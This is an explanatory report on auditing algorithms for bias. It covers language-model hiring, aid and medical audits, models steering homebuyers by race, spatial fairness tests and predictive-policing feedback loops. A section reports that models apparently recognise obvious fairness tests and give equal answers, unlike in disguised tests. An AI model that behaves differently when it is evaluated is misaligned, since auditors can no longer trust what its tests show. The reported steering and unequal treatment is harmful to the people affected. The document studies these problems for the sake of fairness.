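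Finally, a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so some decisions would change even if the name stayed the same. To allow for this, researchers repeat the prompt and compare two rates:

excess = share of answers that change with the name − share that change when nothing changes.

Ministral 3 14B, another model that Young and Matthews tested, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When the two prompts gave a different race or sex for the patient, it changed its decision in 19% of pairs. A study that reported only the 19% would make the model look very sensitive to race or sex.

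### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment for language models. They made up four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave fourteen models one application at a time and had each model output "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview.

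The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap means that white names did better.

| Model | Released | Applicants accepted | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
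| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Only pairs that received different decisions, called discordant pairs, contribute to the gap. If b is the number in which only the white name got a yes, c the number in which only the Black name did, and n the number of all pairs, then

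gap = (b − c)/n.

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so about 698 should favour the white name. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = (510 − 1)²/1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a difference. The statistic for GPT-oss-120b is about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

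Yet GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 12% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences cancelled out across the pairs. They could come from reactions to particular names or from random variation, and one answer per application is not enough to tell which.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the study, was also the only one that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to train out bias may have first reversed the preference for white names and then, in some models, removed the gap. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training, and a single 2023 model is weak evidence about its whole generation.

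The test was also simpler than real recruitment, because the models received the employer, job title, location and date but no job description. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in a similar gender test that used the same advertisements. With results this unstable, the model could easily show a different racial gap in another test.

### Rating people or ranking them

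Other audits have reached conflicting results even for the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, models chose women more often when comparing several job candidates but suggested lower salaries for them when assessing one person at a time.

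Lukk suspected that the form of the question was responsible. He wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or the cost of education, using names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models then rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than white applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 more and Asian applicants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 places lower than white applicants. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 places lower, though that difference could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for Black applicants. The same models could appear to favour Asian applicants when rating requests and disfavour them when ranking, although all these effects are tiny.

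Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, which rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants. The main analysis made 36 comparisons: three formats in three fields, for Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants. At the usual 5% level, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone. None of them was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

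A null result is informative only if the test could have found a difference. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the measured gap between Black and white names was about 0.2 percentage points, and the true gap is unlikely to be much larger than half a percentage point. In hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black names as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian names, but the test was too imprecise to do so in lending or triage. In hiring ratings, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half its size, but it was not statistically significant after the correction.

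The two studies do not directly contradict each other. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models Lukk's own requests for aid, both effects went in the direction he had reported, though neither was significant. The reversal may be specific to charitable aid or to how Lukk wrote the requests, or it may depend on whether models can declare a tie, which Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed.

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was not statistically clear. An employer can remove this advantage by shuffling the list and asking the model again. Without shuffling, the advantage could create a racial gap, for example if the list is alphabetical and surnames early in the alphabet are more common in one group.

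### Tests that models recognise

Lukk also compared obvious tests, in which the requests were identical apart from the names, with disguised tests, in which the applicants' circumstances differed too. He balanced the disguised tests so that every racial group appeared equally often with each set of circumstances.

The typical model split the $10,000 equally every time when race was the only difference, but only 2% of the time in the disguised tests. The average gap between white applicants and another racial group rose from $36 to $121, which is about 5% of an equal share among four people. Part of this increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out.

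An equal split may be the right answer when two people have the same need, so it does not prove that a model has recognised a test. But when the two people differed only in why they needed money, and not in race, the typical model split the sum equally just 3% of the time. This suggests that models have learned to be careful about race in particular.

When Vohra and Ravikiran had their models choose each request's purpose from a list, the models identified every obvious test as a test of fairness. They chose the same answer for 70% of the disguised tests and 74% of similar requests with no racial comparison, so the list probably prompted the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests as tests of fairness.

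The disguised rankings are therefore the more convincing part of the study. Models may tie applicants in obvious tests because they recognize the tests, but that cannot easily explain why the disguised rankings also showed no detectable racial gap, since the models seldom described them as fairness tests.

### Names, dialect and other cues

Almost all of these findings depend on names, and a model may not connect a name with a race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user is Black or white: a first name, African American English (AAE), an earlier conversation with a real user from that group, and an explicit statement. They had three models answer 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law.

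In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed an advantage for white users, and chance could not easily explain the disagreement. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached the opposite conclusion from the majority of cues about a third of the time. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. According to Tonneau and colleagues, it also found that conclusions changed with the cue.

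The team then asked the models to guess each user's race. The table shows how often two of the models identified a user as Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99% | 99% |
| First name | 9–36% | 5–11% |
| AAE | 10% | 15% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A weak cue can make a real bias look smaller than it is. If a model detects race in 20% of applications and accepts Black applicants 5 percentage points less often when it does, the average gap is only 1 point. GPT-5.2 recommended asking for a starting salary $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was white, but the name or other cue by itself had no significant effect.

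However, a model can treat people differently without identifying their race. The third model, OLMo 2, never guessed that a user who wrote in AAE was Black, but its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. It may have been responding to grammar or formality. This helps explain why Törnberg's 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable but rated those who wrote in AAE lower.

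### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States give racial minorities less treatment for pain than they give white patients, and a model trained on medical writing could learn to do the same. An earlier study found racial and gender differences in the treatment that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended. In November 2026 Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models, some under several settings, on the 50 clinician-written cases from that study and on six new ones. They presented each patient as a man and as a woman of each of four races, identified either by an explicit description or by name.

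None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men was significant after correction for the number of tests. A less strict correction, applied separately to each model and outcome, left six significant differences. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. In 237 of the 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases, the data ruled out a difference in rated pain of more than 0.25 points out of 10.

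The evidence on opioids is weaker. The part of the study that used only the six new cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Several models also offered an opioid to nearly every patient in the clinicians' cases, so race could have made little difference there.

The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patients received the high dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital could therefore use a model that passes a fairness test but overprescribes to everyone.

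### The wording of a job advertisement

Most hiring audits vary only the applicant, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) also varied the job advertisement in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. One version of each advertisement welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Six models rated how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10.

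| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

White candidates had the lowest average rating under both wordings, so on average the second wording mostly removed an advantage that the first had given the other groups. That advantage may be a reasonable response to an advertisement that invites minority candidates to apply. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls in the other groups' ratings as a penalty for candidates who are not white, which fits one model, Mistral, better than it fits the average. With the "cultural fit" wording, Mistral rated the other groups 1.27 points below white candidates.

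These effects are far larger than those in the other audits, probably because the prompts stated each candidate's race and gave almost no other information. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), and the biggest commercial models may behave differently. The study is good evidence that the advertisement can change the size of a racial gap, but it is not a reliable guide to how large the gap would be with full résumés.

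How researchers choose their scenarios can matter as much. Alexander and colleagues, who studied AI agents' everyday choices, dropped any scenario in which early trials showed a gap below 12 percentage points, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main comparisons in advance.

### Do names signal race or class?

A common objection to these tests is that a name also suggests how rich or educated someone's family is. Suppose that 60% of the Black names and 20% of the white names in a test suggest a working-class background, and that a model accepts people with such names 5 points less often, whatever their race. The measured racial gap is then

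(0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2 points,

although the model did not respond to race at all.

The field experiments offer some evidence against this explanation for human employers. In the 2003 version of their paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that applicants from better neighbourhoods received more calls, and that the benefit was about the same for Black and white names. If employers had rejected applicants with Black names because they seemed poor, a good address should have helped Black applicants more. According to J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, signs of education such as an associate degree (a two-year college qualification) made no significant difference in Kline and colleagues' experiment. That is weaker evidence, because a two-year degree is a weak sign of someone's background.

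Neither result answers the question for language models, which may associate different things with a name than people do. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effects of race and class. A better test would combine Black and white names with clear signs of a poorer or richer background, such as a scholarship for low-income students or an expensive sport. If the racial gap disappeared among applicants from similar backgrounds, class would be the more likely cause.

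People with Black names lose the same number of interviews under either explanation, but the distinction matters for finding a remedy. It also matters for poor white applicants, because comparing applicants by race can't show how poor white applicants are treated. None of the audits of language models described here varied applicants' class directly.

Lukk's study comes closest, because everyone in it needed money and he varied the reason. When dividing the $10,000, models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, such as by quitting a job. People who had brought it on themselves got $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem, such as losing a job through drinking. Having started treatment added another $795. These differences are several times larger than the racial gaps. Many people judge need in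 the same way, but a welfare office that used such a model would adopt those judgements, perhaps without having decided to.

### Small gaps across many applications

A gap of a point or two affects many people when a model screens large numbers of applicants. If GPT-3.5-turbo's gap held for a million Black applicants, about 21,000 fewer of them would get an interview than if they had white names. A gap of 0.4 points in the other direction would mean about 4,000 fewer interviews for a million white applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo would still easily pass the four-fifths rule, because it accepted about 90% of applicants with Black names and 92% of those with white names, an impact ratio of 0.98.

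Among the employers that Kline and colleagues tested, discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, so a rejected applicant could hope for better treatment elsewhere. If most employers used the same model, an applicant who received a lower score because of their name or writing could be at a disadvantage with all of them, even if the average gap was small.

### From a bare model to a hiring product

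All of these audits tested models with short prompts written by researchers. A hiring product adds its own instructions, extracts information from the résumé, applies the employer's criteria and threshold, and may pass the result to a recruiter. Any of these steps can create a gap or remove one. A test of GPT-5.4-mini is therefore weak evidence about a product such as Workday's screening software, which is the subject of a discrimination lawsuit.

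Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap when the models returned decisions in the structured form that other software uses. Letting two models reason before answering cut the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings from 0.075 points to 0.009, although the estimates are imprecise. In Young and Matthews's study, reasoning had little effect on differences between patients but changed how often some models offered opioids overall.

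Any result from testing a language model on its own is best treated as a reason to test the product that uses it. The company that sells the product can run matched applications through the whole system, using real job advertisements and each employer's threshold. Outsiders without access to the software can send matched applications to employers, as Kline and colleagues did. Their experiment measured the combined effect of the software and the recruiters, which is what applicants face, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a gap. Gaps varied little with the outside company that ran an employer's recruitment website, so screening software was probably not the main reason some employers discriminated more than others. Kline and colleagues sent their applications before employers could screen résumés with today's language models.

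## Location data, policing predictions and housing recommendations

An address can be a strong sign of race or class, often stronger than a name, because people of different races and incomes tend to live apart. In the United States, government policy helped to keep them apart. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods by how risky it thought lending there was. It counted Black residents against an area and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Refusing loans or insurance to whole neighbourhoods became known as redlining.

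A company can produce a similar pattern without knowing anyone's race. Suppose an insurer charges $200 more a year in one part of a city, where 60% of the city's Black drivers and 20% of its white drivers live. Black drivers then pay an average of $80 more than white drivers. Everyone in that area pays the surcharge, including careful drivers and poor white residents. The Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021) gives postcode, age and income as typical inputs to a lending algorithm. Saxena, Horn and colleagues, in *Position*, warn that people treat location as a neutral, technical fact even though it correlates with race and national origin.

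Public mortgage records show how much decisions can vary by place. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) analysed 206,418 applications to Bank of America from 2021. The bank approved 62% of them overall, but 84% of the almost 8,000 applications from one part of northern California. This difference does not show that the bank used addresses in its decisions, since applicants there may have had higher incomes or smaller debts.

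### People missing from phone data

Some systems use location data to decide where to send services, and a place can receive fewer services if few of its residents appear in the data. The usual example is Street Bump, an app Boston introduced in 2012 that used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect and report potholes. Education Week (2013) reported the researcher Kate Crawford's objection that the app would miss potholes in poorer areas and areas with many elderly people, where fewer residents had smartphones.

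Crawford's argument is plausible, but neither that report nor later accounts, such as *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, give a figure for the potholes missed. The number would depend on traffic as well as phones. Suppose one driver in 100 uses the app in a rich area and one in 400 in a poor area. If 200 cars a day pass a pothole, the chance that at least one driver uses the app is 87% in the rich area and 39% in the poor one. After a week, the chance is almost 100% in the rich area and 97% in the poor one. On a quiet street with 20 cars a day, it is only 76% and 30% after a week. The app would miss potholes mainly on the poor area's quiet streets.

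Researchers have measured the gap more directly for data on people's movements. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US health officials and several cities relied on data from SafeGraph, a company that collected locations from about 47 million devices through apps whose users had agreed to share them. SafeGraph concluded that its data represented the population well, but it had checked this by estimating which neighbourhood each device's owner lived in and assuming that owners had the same racial mix as their neighbours. Even if half of a city's residents are Black, Black people may not own half of the phones in the data.

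Coston, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, found a better check. North Carolina records who voted at each polling place, along with their age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters in the 2018 election to 558 polling places and calculated

coverage = (devices on election day − average number on the days before and after) / number of voters.

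Coverage was about 3% at polling places with the youngest and whitest voters and 0.7% at those with the oldest and least white voters. To check whether the buildings themselves explained the gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. Coverage was more negatively correlated with age and with the share of non-white voters on election day than on any of those weekdays.

These figures are for polling places, not individuals, and they do not show why the racial gap exists. Smartphone ownership is probably not the main reason, because 82% of white Americans and 79% of Black Americans had a smartphone in 2019. The age gap is easier to explain by ownership, since 96% of people under 30 had a smartphone but only 53% of those over 65 did.

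Uneven coverage can distort decisions about where to send help. If SafeGraph recorded 300 devices at a site, that would represent 10,000 visitors at 3% coverage but about 43,000 at 0.7%. Coston and colleagues considered a city that puts Covid-19 testing sites in the busiest places. For each additional percentage point of voters over 65, a polling place ranked about four places lower in SafeGraph's data than its turnout justified. The data were also noisy overall. Polling places with 20 extra devices on election day had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters.

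Which groups phone location data underrepresents depends on the app or apps it comes from. *A systematic machine learning approach to measure and assess biases* (Cabrera and Rowe, 2025) compared four sources of UK phone data with the 2021 census. Facebook's coverage ranged from about 2% to 14% of residents across local authority districts, and it tended to be higher in rural districts and those with more people in routine jobs. One dataset that combined many apps tended to have lower coverage in those districts, and also in districts where more people had no qualifications. Combining apps therefore does not guarantee a more representative sample, and a correction designed for one dataset could make another more biased.

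Cameras on vehicles can find damaged roads without relying on residents' phones. Data-Smart City Solutions suggests using such surveys to check whether residents' reports overlook some neighbourhoods, but warns against treating the software as objective.

### How boundaries hide or reveal a gap

Even with complete data, an auditor has to divide the map into areas before comparing them, and the choice of boundaries can determine the result. Suppose a city has four districts, each with 100 people whom a fraud detection system should not flag. The table shows how many of them it flags.

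| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | 30 | 10 |
| **South** | 10 | 30 |

Comparing north with south or west with east hides the gap, as averages by race or by sex do, because the false positive rate is 20% in every half of the city. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. An organisation could exploit it by choosing boundaries that make its system look fair.

Very small areas, like very small groups, can have extreme rates by chance. An earlier method, by Yiqun Xie and colleagues, divides the map in many ways and averages how much the results vary between areas. When Sacharidis and colleagues applied it to the mortgage data, one of the areas it ranked as most suspicious was a part of Iowa where the bank had rejected all five applicants. With a national rejection rate of 38%, the chance that five applicants are all rejected is 0.8%, so a map with thousands of areas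 could easily contain such an area. In another test, the method scored a map of random outcomes as less fair than one where people in the west were twice as likely as those in the east to get a favourable decision.

Sacharidis and colleagues instead adapted the spatial scan test, which epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. For each region, the test compares two explanations of the data: one rate for the whole map, or one rate inside the region and another outside. If k of n people are wrongly flagged, the best-fitting single rate has the log-likelihood

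ℓ(k, n) = k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n).

The evidence that a region differs from the rest is then

ℓ(inside) + ℓ(outside) − ℓ(whole map).

In the example, the north-east has 10 errors among 100 people and the rest of the city has 70 among 300. This gives a value of 4.7, the highest for any single district. The auditor then simulates many maps with the same people in the same places but an equal chance of error for everyone, and records the highest value on each map. Only about 1% of these maps would have a value as high as 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If each district had 10 people instead of 100 and the same error rates, the value would be only 0.47, which chance could easily produce.

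Using the highest value on each simulated map accounts for the auditor having searched many regions. When Sacharidis and colleagues divided the United States into a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells had significantly unusual mortgage approval rates. The Iowa cell was not among them. The researchers also trained a model to tell serious crimes from minor ones in Los Angeles police records. It recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city but significantly fewer, 51%, in part of Hollywood.

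The test only searches the regions it is given, so some grids can still hide a gap. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 52 people, where 54% receive an unfavourable decision overall but 90% do in one small area. Dividing the map into four vertical strips reveals this gap, but four horizontal strips hide it by spreading the affected people out. Auditors therefore repeat the test with grids of different sizes and positions.

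A home address may also reveal too little about where people spend their time. Lettich and colleagues extend the test to people's regular movements. In their example, a lender approves 40% of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, and 60% of everyone else. Together, these places could reveal religion and income even if none of them did so alone. The researchers tested their method on thousands of artificial datasets, so it is still unclear how often such patterns occur in real decisions.

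A statistically significant result shows that outcomes differ by place, but it doesn't show whether the difference is justified. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues that auditors must decide in advance how much outcomes may vary between places in a fair system. Auditors who allowed no variation would fault a lender for approving more loans where people earn more, while those who allowed any amount would excuse racial discrimination in a segregated city, where it also appears as a difference between places.

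### Satellite maps of poverty

Governments in poorer countries often lack recent data on where poor people live, and some use satellite images to fill the gaps. Researchers survey households in a sample of places, train a model to predict wealth from images of those places, and use it to map wealth everywhere else. These maps have helped to target aid in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

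Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested this approach in ten countries. They measured how well the predictions ranked places by wealth, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0 meaning no better than chance. The scores were 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. Much of the national accuracy came from distinguishing towns from countryside, a difference that is easy to see in satellite images and closely related to wealth in most of the countries.

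This matters for aid programmes that serve only towns or only the countryside. The researchers simulated programmes that help the poorest fifth of places. With a national programme, 54% to 71% of the places chosen were truly among the poorest fifth, compared with 46% to 65% with an urban programme.

National programmes can also favour towns or the countryside, for two reasons that work in opposite directions. First, as with thin credit files, limited information pulls predictions towards the average. Rural places are usually poorer than average, so the predictions make them look richer than they are. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the simulated aid than they would have if it had been allocated using the survey data. Adding random errors to the survey data usually had a similar effect, so this problem is not specific to satellite images.

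Second, the model can overestimate wealth in built-up areas. It may rank a slum with dense housing and paved roads above a village that is better off. This seems to have been the stronger effect in the Philippines and the United States, where wealth was less closely tied to urban living. Rural areas there received 2 to 3 percentage points too much aid, at the expense of poor urban areas.

Aiken and colleagues tried correcting the average prediction separately for urban and rural places. This often brought aid closer to what the surveys implied, but it always moved aid towards the countryside, so it could increase errors where the model was already missing the urban poor. Setting a separate threshold for each type of area worked better in the simulations. Both corrections needed accurate records of which places were urban, and they helped little when the researchers also used satellite images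 to estimate this.

### How police records can reinforce themselves

A poverty map does not change how many poor people live in a village, but a crime map can change how many crimes the police record there. PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used, predicts where crimes will occur from the times and places of earlier ones. It borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes, in which each shock temporarily raises the chance of another nearby:

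predicted rate in an area = usual rate + sum over past crimes of θω e^(−ω × time since the crime).

Here θ is the number of further crimes expected to follow each crime, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. The formula does not include residents' race or income. Its data include both crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover, which they can do only where they patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, each with its own colour, and the urn holds a ball for each crime recorded so far. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

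Let a and b be the numbers of balls for A and B, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The probability that the next new ball is for A is

aλ_A / (aλ_A + bλ_B).

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, this simplifies to a/(a + b), which is A's current share of the records. A city that starts with 60% of its records in A will therefore, on average, keep sending 60% of its patrols there. The extra patrols keep producing extra records, so the mistake persists. The final share also depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

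If the crime rates differ, the odds that the next record comes from B rather than A are

(b/a) × (λ_B/λ_A).

Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 52% of them. But the odds that the next recorded crime is in B are always 1.1 times the ratio of B's recorded crimes to A's, so B's share of the records tends to keep rising, and in the long run B gets all the patrols.

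However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. Ignoring chance, if both neighbourhoods start with m records, then b/m = (a/m)^1.1. The total number of records would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold before B had 90% of them. When the difference in crime is small and records are kept permanently, the more realistic danger is that an initial imbalance persists. Larger differences in crime, or software that discards old records, can make B's share grow much faster.

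### The Oakland simulations

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol against drug crime in Oakland, California. They started with real police records and used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. According to Ensign and colleagues, the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

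Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model and compared the area that had the most police records with two others. The last row is calculated from their formula.

| | Busiest area and second busiest | Busiest area and a random area |
|---|---|---|
| Past drug crimes recorded | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug crimes per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Busiest area's fair share of patrols | 57% | 61% |
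| Share using only crimes police discover | 100% | 100% |
| Share if residents' reports count equally | 60% | 66% |

The police had recorded 87 times as many drug crimes in the busiest area as in the random one, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. This initial gap matters for race because police arrest Black Americans for drug offences far more often than would be expected from their drug use as measured in surveys.

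Residents' reports reduce the feedback considerably because they don't depend on where officers go. But the last row is based on the assumption that people everywhere report crimes at the same rate. Residents who distrust the police may report less, and drug use often has no victim to report it.

The researchers also found a way to correct the feedback. If officers spend 90% of their time in A, the software should keep only 10% of the crimes they discover there. In general, let x be A's share of patrols. The chance of adding a record is then

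- for A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x.

The factors x and 1 − x appear in both, so they cancel, and new records accumulate in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, the true ratio of crime. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase has the same effect without discarding data. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's input, without changing the software. Over 300 simulated years, its predictions varied around the right ratio, though still with a lot of noise.

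The correction accounts only for how often officers visit. If they stop more people in A than in B for the same behaviour, λ_A depends on their conduct as well as on crime, and the corrected data will still overstate crime in A.

Evidence from actual patrols is less alarming than the simulations. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues reported on a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which officers followed the software's map on some days and a crime analyst's map on others. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This suggests that the software was no more biased than the analysts it replaced, but both relied on police records, so both could have sent officers to the wrong places. The trial also compared individual days, so it could have missed feedback, which may take years to build up. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol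 in 2020.

### Where language models tell people to live

People looking for a home can now ask a chatbot where to search, and the property site Zillow works inside ChatGPT. Human estate agents have a history of steering buyers towards or away from areas because of the buyers' race, which US fair-housing law forbids. Investigators test for steering by sending matched buyers of different races to agents.

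Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, ran a similar test on seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.1. They told each model to act as an estate agent and recommend five postcodes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer from another state. They described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or left race unstated. Some prompts included no other details about the buyer, while others included one of four sets of preferences, such as good schools and a safe area, or nightlife and public transport. In a third version, they also asked the model to infer the buyer's priorities before choosing. They repeated each combination 20 times, which produced 20,160 responses.

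For each group of buyers, the researchers calculated the correlation between how often a model recommended a postcode and the share of its residents who were the same race as the buyer. The table counts the significant correlations across seven models and four cities, so the maximum for each group and prompt is 28.

| Buyer | Race only | Preferences added | Priorities inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
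| Black | 6 towards, 0 away | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards, 0 away | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards, 0 away |

"Towards" means that the model favoured areas with more residents of the buyer's race. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results in 252 tests, and the table contains 63, so most are probably real, though any single result is less reliable. Mistral Large had the strongest correlation, 0.90 for Black buyers in Los Angeles, but judging by the p-value, it was based on only about eight postcodes.

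A correlation for one group does not prove steering, because a model might recommend the same areas to everyone. This may especially explain the results for white buyers, since in Houston some models also favoured whiter areas for Black and Hispanic buyers when the models inferred the buyer's priorities. Comparing buyers directly is more informative. The study reports that in Chicago, when the buyers were families who wanted good schools, parks and a safe area, GPT-4o and Claude recommended mostly Black postcodes on the South Side to Black families, many with high poverty and low incomes. They mainly recommended better-off areas on the North Side to white and Hispanic families and those of unstated race.

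The effect of preferences depended on the buyer and the city. Adding them turned most of the significant results for Hispanic buyers from "towards" to "away", and did the same for Black buyers in Houston. A preference for a fixed budget and a short commute produced little steering outside Houston. Words such as "safe" and "community" may leave a model more room to apply stereotypes than a price limit does, though the study did not test individual words.

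Class can affect the recommendations too. In a 2024 audit by Eric Liu and colleagues, cited by Samad and colleagues, GPT-4 often recommended areas with fewer opportunities to people with Section 8 vouchers, a US rent subsidy for low-income households. It also tended to direct Black and white people to areas where their own race was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities.

These results may not apply to the chatbots people use now. All seven models in the newer study are several generations old, and the researchers turned off internet access. The prompts also stated the buyer's race. Few real buyers would do that, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might infer their race.

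The study tried to reduce the bias by asking the model to infer the buyer's priorities, but this did not work reliably. Compared with prompts that only added preferences, it reduced Claude's correlation for Black buyers from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago but raised it from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. For Black buyers in Houston, it removed the significant correlations with the share of Black residents, but some models then favoured whiter areas. A company that tested the prompt in only one of these cities could draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

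## How biased outputs become discriminatory decisions, and the law that applies

A model's score affects people only when an organisation acts on it. The organisation decides how many people to select, whether staff may override the score, and what happens to those selected. These choices can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in treatment.

### Small score gaps and scarce places

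Many systems rank people for a limited number of jobs, flats or hospital places. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 100, and the average is 500 in group A and 480 in group B. The groups overlap so much that a random member of B outscores a random member of A 44% of the time. The share of each group above a threshold is

selection rate = 1 − Φ((threshold − group average) / standard deviation),

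where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap, percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 600 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 | 0.73 |
| 700 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.61 |

If each group has 1,000 applicants and there are 37 places, the score threshold is about 700. Group A gets 23 places and group B gets 14, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer using the same model to fill 921 places would set the threshold at 500 and pass.

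If the groups are equally qualified and the 20 points are an error in the model, group B loses 6% of its places to that error at a threshold of 400 and 39% at 700. But the gap in percentage points is smallest at 700, so a regulator who looked only at that gap would rank the most selective employer as the fairest.

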